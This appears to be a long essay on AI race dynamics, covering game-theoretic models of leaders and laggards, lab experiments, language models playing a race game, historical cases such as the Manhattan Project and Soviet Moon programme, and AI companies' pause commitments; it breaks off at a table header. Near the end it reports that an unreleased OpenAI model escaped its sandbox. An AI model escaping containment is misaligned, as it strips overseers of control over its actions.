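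and speed up if Π/B is smaller. Restraint by one laboratory raises every rival's chance of winning. A rival with a better chance has less room to improve it, which is a reason to slow down. But the prize also becomes a larger part of what the rival expects, which is a reason to hurry. With a large prize, the first effect is stronger, because the prize already makes up most of what the rival expects.

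Two evenly matched laboratories always meet the condition, but three meet it only if the prize is more than three times B. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is exactly three times B, so a small act of restraint by one laboratory has no effect on the others. But if one of the three makes a large cut in its research share, from 50% to 0.06%, the other two lower theirs to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.

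By the same reasoning, a rival with a chance p of winning slows down only if Π/B is above (1 − 2p)/p². A laggard with a 10% chance would slow down only if the prize were worth more than 80 times B, so both laggards in the table speed up slightly when the leader eases off. If the leader slows down enough to raise the laggard's chance from 10% to 30%, the unconvinced laggard's hurdle rises from 3.6% to 5.5%. The convinced laggard's hurdle rises a little, then falls to 10.0%, slightly below where it began. A leader's restraint can therefore draw an unconvinced rival back into the race, while a convinced one hurries almost as much as before.

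A rule that binds every laboratory avoids this problem. If they all delay their arrival dates by the same amount, nobody's odds change. Each laboratory's best common speed is then the one at which V equals r, whatever the size of the prize. In this extension of the model, a laboratory that expects a prize of 30B and one that expects 3B would choose the same speed limit. Their different beliefs about the prize matter only once the limit is agreed, because either could still improve its odds by secretly going faster. A laggard convinced that the prize is large would gain the most from doing so.

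Gan finds that if laboratories published every capability finding fully and immediately, none could get ahead, which would remove this temptation. The size of the prize would again not affect how fast anyone chose to go. But real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it. A laboratory that was behind and convinced the prize was large would also have a strong reason to keep its best findings to itself.

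## What the leader knows about its rival's interest

A laboratory that hides its findings also hides how hard it is trying to win. In the race with known capabilities, this is a problem for the leader, which loses if it underestimates the laggard's stake. A rival's indifference therefore helps only if the leader can see it and trust it to last until the race ends.

The closest formal model deals with a different unknown, which is how capable the rival is.

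### When the unknown is capability

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each of the two states has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety level, as before. State 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead raises the odds of winning. A performance lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and 99.8% if m is 20. In the limit of infinite m, the better performer always wins, as in the original model.

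Two states that know they are level show why decisiveness is dangerous. If one of them gives up a small amount ε of safety, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when

s = 2/(me),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With a stake of 0.9, both states take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2. They choose a safety level of 0.37 when m is 6 and 0.11 when m is 20.

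Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect early research to be less decisive, and therefore safer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government then spent heavily to speed up its work.

As in the original model, states may know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only their own. When capabilities become public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are close cut their precautions sharply. The second effect is stronger only in decisive races. In the paper's main illustration, where μ is 1.44 and the stake is 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once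 m passes about 6. The original model's finding that information can add danger comes from the extreme case with no luck.

Luck matters more under public knowledge because the danger comes from close rivals. When luck plays a larger part, a small cut in safety no longer decides a race between close rivals, so both sides quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from states that believe they are weak, and a little more luck hardly changes their odds.

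Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the United States would think it was too far behind to catch up and give way. But he offered no proof, and the Americans, who privately believed they were behind, built missiles faster. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly showed a small Soviet lead, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. This second case is less clear, since Sputnik may also have changed how much Americans cared about space.

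Whatever the states know, a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness also adds to the risk. If the loser accounts for half of the risk, two states with a stake of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities choose a safety level 55% as high as they would if only the winner's carelessness mattered, unless the ceiling of 1 on safety levels applies.

In all three cases, the uncertainty is about capability, not the value of the prize. Both states know they have the same stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention uncertainty about the prize's value only in a note, as the subject of a related literature. They come closest to unequal stakes when they let some states mind a disaster more than others, and they expect democracies to mind it more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy than it would against another democracy.

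### When the unknown is the rival's stake

The following example does not come from any of these papers. It uses the earlier race without luck, with an advantage of 0.3 for the leader. The leader chooses its safety level first and cannot change it afterwards. With probability q, the laggard's stake is 0.3 or less, which is too low for it to compete even if the leader takes full precautions. Otherwise its stake is 1. The laggard knows its own stake, but the leader knows only q.

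The leader has two sensible choices:

- It can deter both kinds of rival with a safety level of 0.3. It then always wins, and its payoff is 0.3.
- It can take full precautions. An unconvinced laggard stays behind, and the leader gets 1. A convinced laggard overtakes with a safety level just under 0.7, and the leader gets (1 − e₁)0.7, where e₁ is its own stake.

A level between 0.3 and 1 would be worse than full precautions, because a convinced laggard would overtake anyway, and with a less safe AI. Full precautions are therefore the better choice when

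q + (1 − q)(1 − e₁)0.7 > 0.3.

A leader with a stake of 1 takes full precautions only if q is above 0.3, and a leader with a stake of 0.8 only if q is above about 0.19. A leader with a stake of 0.5 always takes full precautions, since even certain defeat by a fairly careful rival is worth 0.35 to it.

The leader's own conviction now matters, although it had no effect when the leader knew the laggard's stake and both chose at the same time. Part of the change comes from moving first. A leader with a stake below about 0.57 would rather lose to a convinced rival at 0.7 than win at 0.3, even if it were certain that the rival was convinced. Above that level, the leader's stake matters only because the leader is uncertain about the laggard's.

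Under deterrence, the chance of disaster is 70%, whether or not the laggard is convinced. Under full precautions, it is 0.3(1 − q), because a disaster can happen only if the laggard is convinced and wins.

| Chance that the rival is unconvinced, q | Leader's stake 1 | Leader's stake 0.8 | Leader's stake 0.5 | Leader's stake 1, rival's stake known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 70% | 27% | 63% |
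| 25% | 70% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 35% |

In the second row, two leaders face the same rival with the same doubts, but the more convinced leader creates three times as much danger as the other, even though there is a one-in-four chance that nobody is trying to overtake it.

The last column gives the average risk if the leader learns the laggard's stake before choosing. The leader then takes full precautions against an unconvinced laggard and deters a convinced one, so the risk is 0.7(1 − q). Knowing the stake makes a suspicious leader safer, because it no longer has to deter a rival that was never going to compete, but it makes a trusting leader more dangerous. At q = 50%, the leader would otherwise take full precautions and sometimes lose to a moderately careful rival, but once it knows the rival is convinced, it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Learning a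 rival's capability can also either reduce or increase the danger.

A fully convinced leader with a longer lead must be surer that its rival is unconvinced before it takes a chance on that. With a stake of 1, it needs q to be above Δ, so a leader that is 0.6 ahead must be more than 60% sure. Deterrence already gives this leader a safety level of 0.6, so it has less to gain from taking the chance than a leader with a shorter lead.

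The low figures in the table depend on the leader being unable to respond. If the leader could see the laggard overtaking and cut its own safety in response, the laggard might cut its safety again, and the two could end up at the levels that deterrence would have produced.

### A rival that feigns disinterest

Convinced and unconvinced laggards both want the leader to think they are unconvinced. A convinced laggard can get almost 0.7 by overtaking a fully careful leader, but nothing if the leader deters it. An unconvinced laggard with a stake of 0.17 gets 0.83 from staying behind a fully careful leader, but only 0.25 behind one whose level of care is 0.3. Since either kind would claim not to care about winning, the leader can't use that claim to tell which kind it faces.

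A sacrifice would not work as a signal if it were equally large for both kinds of laggard. The convinced laggard gains 0.7 from being believed and the unconvinced one gains 0.58, so the convinced one would be willing to sacrifice more. Giving up capability is a better signal. A convinced laggard that openly scraps enough chips to widen the gap from 0.3 to 0.9 can expect at most 0.1 from overtaking. An unconvinced laggard that does the same loses nothing in the model, because it would have lost the race anyway, though a real company would lose the income those chips could have earned.

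A laggard may sometimes want to look more interested than it is. It would have a reason to seem eager to race if it hoped for the shared discoveries in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but a reason to seem uninterested if it hoped to overtake the leader. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) describes a similar conflict in international crises, though its model is about strength rather than how much a state values the prize. A strong state wants to look strong while it bargains, to get a better deal, but would rather look weak if war comes, so that it can surprise its opponent.

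The Soviet Union denied for two decades that it had tried to land people on the Moon. Its spokesmen said that it preferred satellites and robotic probes, and the secret lasted until 1989, when American engineers came across a Soviet lunar lander in Moscow (Little, 2019, *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing*). The Soviet journalist Yaroslav Golovanov later explained that the Soviets had kept the programme secret at first so that no one would overtake it, and afterwards to hide that the Americans had.

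### A rival that becomes convinced late

A rival's honest statement that it isn't interested can also go out of date. In July 1963 Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told a British astronomer that his country had rejected a crewed Moon landing, at least for the time being. According to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*, he was telling the truth, and some in the American press concluded that NASA was "racing itself". Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon* reproduces a statement from that October in which Khrushchev said the Soviet Union had no plans "at the present time" to send cosmonauts to the Moon.

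On 3 August 1964, the Soviet leadership signed a secret decree to land cosmonauts on the Moon in 1967 or 1968. In *A secret uncovered*, Siddiqi (2004), who found a draft of the decree in a Russian archive, traces the decision partly to news reports that NASA was serious about Apollo. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, Soviet managers were most alarmed by an American test in May 1964 that put a dummy Apollo spacecraft into orbit. The leader's visible progress had helped convince its rival to race. Official Soviet denials of interest in the Moon sounded much the same whether or not they were true.

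A leader that needs time to be careful therefore has to estimate how long its rival will stay unconvinced. Suppose a leader with a stake of 1 is 60% sure that its rival is unconvinced today, and full precautions would take three more years. If an unconvinced rival has a 20% chance of changing its mind each year, the chance that it is still unconvinced when the precautions are complete is 0.6 × 0.8³, or 31%, just above the 30% that the leader in the example needs. If full precautions took four years, the chance would be 25%, and the leader would choose deterrence from the start.

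Opinions at Chinese AI companies might change in this way. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that these companies now believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and warns that the range of accepted opinion can shift quickly.

### What investment and inspections can show

Spending is harder to fake than a statement, but it is hard to interpret. The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs (part 2)* reports that American satellites followed the construction of a Soviet launch site throughout the mid-1960s. By October 1965, CIA analysts had put the site's cost at $300–360 million. NASA's equivalent site accounted for about 2% of Apollo's cost, so they estimated that the Soviet programme would cost between $10 billion and $18 billion. They could tell that the programme was about as large as Apollo, but not whether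 it was meant for a Moon landing or a space station. Definitive proof that it was meant for a Moon landing came only in 1969, when the Soviet Union tested a lunar lander in Earth orbit.

In January 1965, five months after the secret decree, American intelligence agencies still judged that the Soviets were probably not aiming to beat Apollo. The slow construction had puzzled the analysts, who saw little point in entering such a race to finish second. But slow work can result from a lack of money as well as a lack of interest, and Siddiqi lists insufficient funding among the reasons for the rocket's delays. In the race model's terms, the analysts saw the combined effect of the laggard's stake and its capability, and had to guess how much each contributed.

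Observers of China face the same difficulty. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra electricity does little for its most advanced AI while it lacks advanced chips. Signs of China's interest are mixed. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* describes a senior official who called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and engineers at leading laboratories who consider a threat to human existence a distant concern.

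The leader's own side may also have reasons to portray the rival as determined. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for lighter regulation and military contracts, though some who make this argument sincerely believe it. In 1963 and 1964, the CIA analyst Sayre Stevens drafted two reports that found no good evidence of a Soviet Moon programme, and the agency published neither. Stevens suspected that a superior, Albert Wheelon, wanted to protect Apollo. Wheelon did not recall intervening and said his only concern would have been to make sure of the facts. Stevens admitted that his evidence was inconclusive.

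Formal verification would check what a rival does instead of what it believes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers inspections for undeclared computing centres, protection for whistleblowers, and records that track each chip's ownership. Inspections work less well if a developer can spread training across many small sites, although whistleblowers and chip records could still expose the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade such checks. Top American officials doubt that anyone could credibly verify or enforce an AI agreement with China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026).

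Imperfect checks could still help a leader that is unsure of its rival. Suppose that the leader in the example takes full precautions, and that inspectors have a probability v of spotting a convinced laggard's attempt to overtake in time for the leader to drop to 0.3 and win. If the leader's stake is 1, it now needs

q > 0.3(1 − v)/(1 − 0.3v).

With an even chance of a timely warning that its rival is convinced, the leader needs to be only 18% sure that the rival is unconvinced to take full precautions, instead of 30%. With a 90% chance of a warning, it needs to be only 4% sure. At q = 25%, the leader would take full precautions if its checks had that 90% chance, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to about 50%. The risk stays that high because the leader still cuts its precautions when it learns that its rival is convinced.

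The warning also has to arrive early enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models pacing with a delay before rivals see a firm's progress. The delay represents the gap between the AI the firm has released and the more capable AI it may be using internally. Inspectors who examined only released products would learn of a challenge after that delay, when the laggard might already be ahead.

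## Experiments on favourites, underdogs and unsafe choices

The models so far assume that each developer works out its best choice and expects its rival to do the same. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. In one experiment, pairs of people played a simplified AI race. Economists have also run many laboratory contests between unequal players. Most of this evidence comes from players who differ in position or ability, not in how much they value the prize.

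### The race model behind the experiment

The AI race experiment is based on a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two companies develop AI over many rounds and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each. Unsafe development is s times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but it can lead to a setback that wipes out the company's own earnings. The risk of a setback is p for a company that always chooses Unsafe and p/2 for one that does so half the time. The companies share a market income in every round, and the one that finishes first also wins a large prize.

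The model simulates a population of players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Some always choose Safe, some always choose Unsafe, and some start with Safe and then copy their rival's last choice.

Suppose the prize is much larger than the income along the way. Two companies that always choose Unsafe finish s times sooner than two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. They do worse than two careful companies if s(1 − p) is below 1, which means

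p > 1 − 1/s.

But a careless company that meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so careful strategies spread only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if everyone were careful, but most end up being careless.

Neither threshold depends on the size of the prize, because a setback destroys the prize. The size matters only when the prize is small enough that the income companies earn during the race is significant by comparison. At a setback risk of 60%, careless companies dominate if the prize is much larger than that income, and careful ones dominate if it is much smaller. A company's belief about the prize could therefore make a large difference, but Han and colleagues give every company the same belief.

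### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

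The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. A winner's chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who had a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. The loser kept their earnings from the rounds and faced no risk of a setback.

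The table illustrates how strong the temptation was. It gives a player's expected earnings against a rival that always chooses Safe in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single Unsafe choice is enough to win, and it adds little risk even when the maximum risk is highest. A player that is ahead therefore has good reason to return to Safe, as long as its rival does not try to catch up.

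Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, recording them publicly before they collected the data. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels (p = 0.84 for the difference). At the 90% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe that often would have lost everything about half the time.

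The researchers added the 10% version later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other versions was barely significant (p = 0.049). The groups also differed in other ways. For example, about two thirds of the players in the 10% version were South African, compared with less than a quarter in the 60% version. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

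### Players who fall behind

The experiment's best-known result comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. In regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the log-odds of an Unsafe choice were 0.607 higher (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%.

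Position had a weaker effect. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. In the same regression, the effect of position varied with what had happened in the previous round.

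| Previous round | Change in log-odds for each step ahead | Chance of Unsafe one step ahead, if 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Players who were ahead were therefore more careful mainly when they had just chosen Safe. The effect of being ahead differed significantly between players who had just chosen Safe and those who had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.011 for the interaction). Without the control for first-round choices, the coefficient of −0.296 shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that assume position has the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The paper's title claims more than these results support.

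Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal. The same warning applies to the response to rivals. The coefficient for the rival's previous choice fell from 0.607 to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a different regression that allowed for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe choices. Some of what looks like copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

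These results give some support to the idea that a laggard gambles and a leader eases off. But both players were competing for the same 100 points, so the experiment tested the effect of being ahead or behind, not the effect of unequal beliefs about the prize. A laggard who doubted the prize's value might have behaved quite differently from one who was convinced of it. The setback also harmed only the winner, so players had no reason to fear a disaster caused by their rival, whereas in most of the models covered so far they would.

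### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same game and compared them with the human players. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
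| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of choices into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, whereas every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people changed their behaviour only a little.

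The AI models also differed in what predicted their choices. In a statistical model of people's decisions, the rival's previous choice accounted for 48% of the predictive weight. It accounted for 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, for which the gap between the players was the strongest predictor.

In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, the model chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. Position hardly affected GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 84% and 87% of the time, respectively. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as willing to take large risks, leaders instead chose Unsafe more often than laggards. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because the copies that had taken the most risks were in front.

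Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to their choices.

The results show that a language model can't simply stand in for a person, or for another model, in this game. They are much weaker evidence of what AI companies or governments would do. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the effect of a new round correctly only 22% of the time. These races also don't test unequal beliefs, because every copy was competing for the same prize.

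### Favourites who keep trying

The argument that a leader will slow down depends on the favourite relaxing once the underdog is discouraged. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich, who played 30 rounds of a lottery contest in randomly matched pairs. In each round, they had 600 points to spend on tickets and kept any they did not spend. The prize was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last 10.

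Every player received one ticket per point in half of the sessions, while in the other half one player in each pair received two. Theory predicts that both players in an unequal pair will spend less than equal players, and by the same amount. The table gives players' average spending in later rounds, when they had some experience.

| Prize | Equal players | Weaker player | Stronger player | Theory, equal players | Theory, either unequal player |
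|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 54 | 59 | 50 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 260 | 191 | 259 | 250 | 222 |

The weaker players spent less than evenly matched players did, by 10% for the small prize and 27% for the large one. The stronger players spent about as much as they would have against an equal, so the fall in total effort came from the weaker players. If developers behaved this way, a leader might keep racing hard against a rival that had cut back, especially when the prize was large.

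March and Sahm suggest that favourites feel they deserve to win. In their explanation, people feel the disappointment of receiving less than they expected more strongly than the pleasure of receiving more. A favourite expects to win, so losing would disappoint it more, and it competes as if the prize were larger. In the race model's terms, a lead could raise a developer's stake in winning.

The evidence that favourites do not relax is weaker than the averages suggest. For the large prize, the stronger players' spending changed by an estimated −1 point, with a standard error of 22, so the data are also compatible with the 28-point drop that theory predicts. The weaker players' discouragement may have been partly temporary or partly due to which players had that role. The researchers gave the weaker role first to the more cautious half of each session, then swapped the roles. In the last three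 rounds, after the swap, weaker players spent 230 points, only 10% less than evenly matched players.

Favourites have spent less effort in other experiments. March and Sahm report that in one study, both players spent less when one had a fourfold advantage, although the stronger player did not spend less when the advantage was twofold. In another, both spent less at an advantage of about 2.3 to 1, but the prize was only 20 pence. A favourite may therefore relax when it is far ahead or when little is at stake. Neither condition describes a close race between developers who expect AI to decide the future.

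### Contests with unequal prizes

Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do Too Many Cooks Always Spoil the Stew*, came closer to testing unequal valuations, as distinct from unequal ability. They ran lotteries and highest-bidder-wins auctions, and to some of them they added a "rent-defending buyer", who valued the outcome more than the other bidders did and bid to stop them from winning.

As theory predicted, the auctions produced more waste than the lotteries, and adding the buyer reduced the waste. This fits the idea that unequal valuations can make a contest less intense. But waste was generally still above the predicted level, and the bids of the buyers, who valued the prize most, were furthest from the predictions. Adding a buyer also brought in a competitor with a different aim, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of unequal valuations.

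*Sequential Contests Theoretical Experimental Evidence* covers a cleaner case, a lottery contest between two players who value the prize differently. One player invests first, and the other sees that investment before choosing its own. In one version, each player's valuation is private.

The order of moves can matter a great deal in theory. In the earlier lottery with valuations of 4 and 1, total spending was 0.8. If the convinced player moves first, it does best to spend 1 instead of 0.64. The unconvinced player then has nothing to gain by competing and drops out, so total spending rises to 1. If the unconvinced player moves first, it spends about 0.06 and the convinced player about 0.44, for a total of 0.5.

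### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines unequal prizes with a disaster that harms both players, but the AI race game could be adapted to do so. Two players would play a single round. One of them, chosen at random, would start a quarter of a step ahead, so that position would not depend on past choices. Safe would again be worth 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, so the laggard could win only if it chose Unsafe and the leader chose Safe. If the winner had chosen Unsafe, there would be a 60% chance of a disaster that left both players with nothing.

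A player who lost without a disaster would get 50 points. Winning would earn a convinced player 500 points and an unconvinced one 60, and both players would know these amounts. Their stakes would then be 0.9 and about 0.17, the same as those of the two developers in the first example. Losing has to earn some points, because otherwise every player would have a stake of 1, however large the prize.

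Against a careful leader, a convinced laggard would expect 200 points (0.4 × 500) from choosing Unsafe and 50 from staying behind. An unconvinced laggard would expect only 24 points from choosing Unsafe, so it would stay behind. The leader should therefore choose Unsafe against a convinced laggard and Safe against an unconvinced one, whatever its own prize. In theory, the chance of disaster is 60% if the laggard is convinced and zero if it is not.

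The most informative pairing would be a convinced leader and an unconvinced laggard. If these leaders chose Safe, that would support the argument that an unconvinced rival lets the leader slow down. If many chose Unsafe, either conviction makes them reckless even without pressure from the laggard, or they are as reluctant to relax as the favourites in Munich were. Comparing them with unconvinced leaders facing the same kind of laggard would help separate these explanations, because only the leader's prize would differ.

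A second version could hide the head start from both players. A convinced player might then choose Unsafe even against an indifferent rival, as in the race where nobody knows who is ahead. Testing beliefs directly would be harder. The experimenters could offer every winner the same unknown prize and give the players different evidence about its size, but a player who saw their rival taking risks might conclude that the prize was large, which would narrow the difference in belief.

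## What leaders have done when rivals fell back

Nobody has run that experiment, but real leaders have faced rivals that dropped out or seemed to care less than they did. How those leaders behaved is rougher evidence, because each case happened once and we can't rerun it with a more eager rival.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany gave up

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe knew how able their former colleagues were.

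Germany gave up on an atomic bomb in 1942, when the American programme was only getting up to speed. In the first months of that year, the German army decided that a bomb could not arrive in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, in June, and Speer wrote in his memoirs that the bomb project ended that autumn. A small effort to build a reactor continued. In the United States, General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942.

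The Allies took two more years to be sure of this. British intelligence had concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb programme, but Groves wanted firmer proof. It came in late November 1944, when an American mission called Alsos found the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

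Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the surrender. He also recalled great pressure to finish before the Potsdam conference of Allied leaders. The first test took place on 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

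One scientist, a Polish physicist on the British team named Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos in December 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why others stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers.

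Germany was not the only opponent, so the American case is weaker evidence than it seems against the argument that a leader slows down when its rival loses interest. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project discussed using the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, and in April 1945 Groves told the secretary of war that Japan had always been the expected target. The United States therefore had reason to want the bomb whether or not Germany was building one. It also had strong reason not to wait while soldiers were dying, so it resembled the impatient leader whose pace does not depend on the laggard.

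The case is also better evidence about speed than about safety. In models of AI races, a slower leader is usually safer. It is much less clear that another year of work on the bomb would have prevented a disaster, since the main harm came from using it as intended.

The case is better evidence about what leaders know, because the United States spent two years racing a rival that had already dropped out. The American success then helped to create a new rival, the Soviet Union. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of his secret police, to turn a modest Soviet programme into a crash effort.

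### A promise to wait when ahead

The AI company Anthropic has written down what it would do with a clear lead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on what competitors do.

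Anthropic's most relevant promise is to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". The wording is the same in the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

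Under version 3.4, a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, the same one the leader faces in the race model. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

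The clause covers any reason that no competitor will soon catch up, whether rivals can't build the model or don't want to. But a lack of interest is hard to prove, and Anthropic asks for clear evidence. The fully convinced leader in the earlier example needed to be only 30% sure that its rival was unconvinced, so a leader that waited for clear evidence would miss many chances to be careful.

Anthropic's second promise depends on how safe its competitors are. If all the developers of such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay its own models until it does. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay its models.

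The policy was always less binding than it may have looked. Someone who pushed for the new version writes in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The new version is also easy to change, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. But the company can also pause when the policy does not require it to. Anthropic (2026) said so explicitly in April, and the July version adds that the company would "strongly consider" doing so.

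The policy is therefore good evidence that one developer, Anthropic, thinks a lead gives a company room to be cautious. It doesn't show that Anthropic would act on this belief, since a company that expects to fall behind soon would give up little by promising to wait when ahead.

### Pauses without a lead

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back when neither had a secure lead. In May, Arbel and Tokson observed in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the leading laboratories were changing places in performance rankings every month.

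OpenAI paused first. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped a planned release.

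On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and restricted its own staff's use of one (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He also announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model, which he might extend if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January.

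| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
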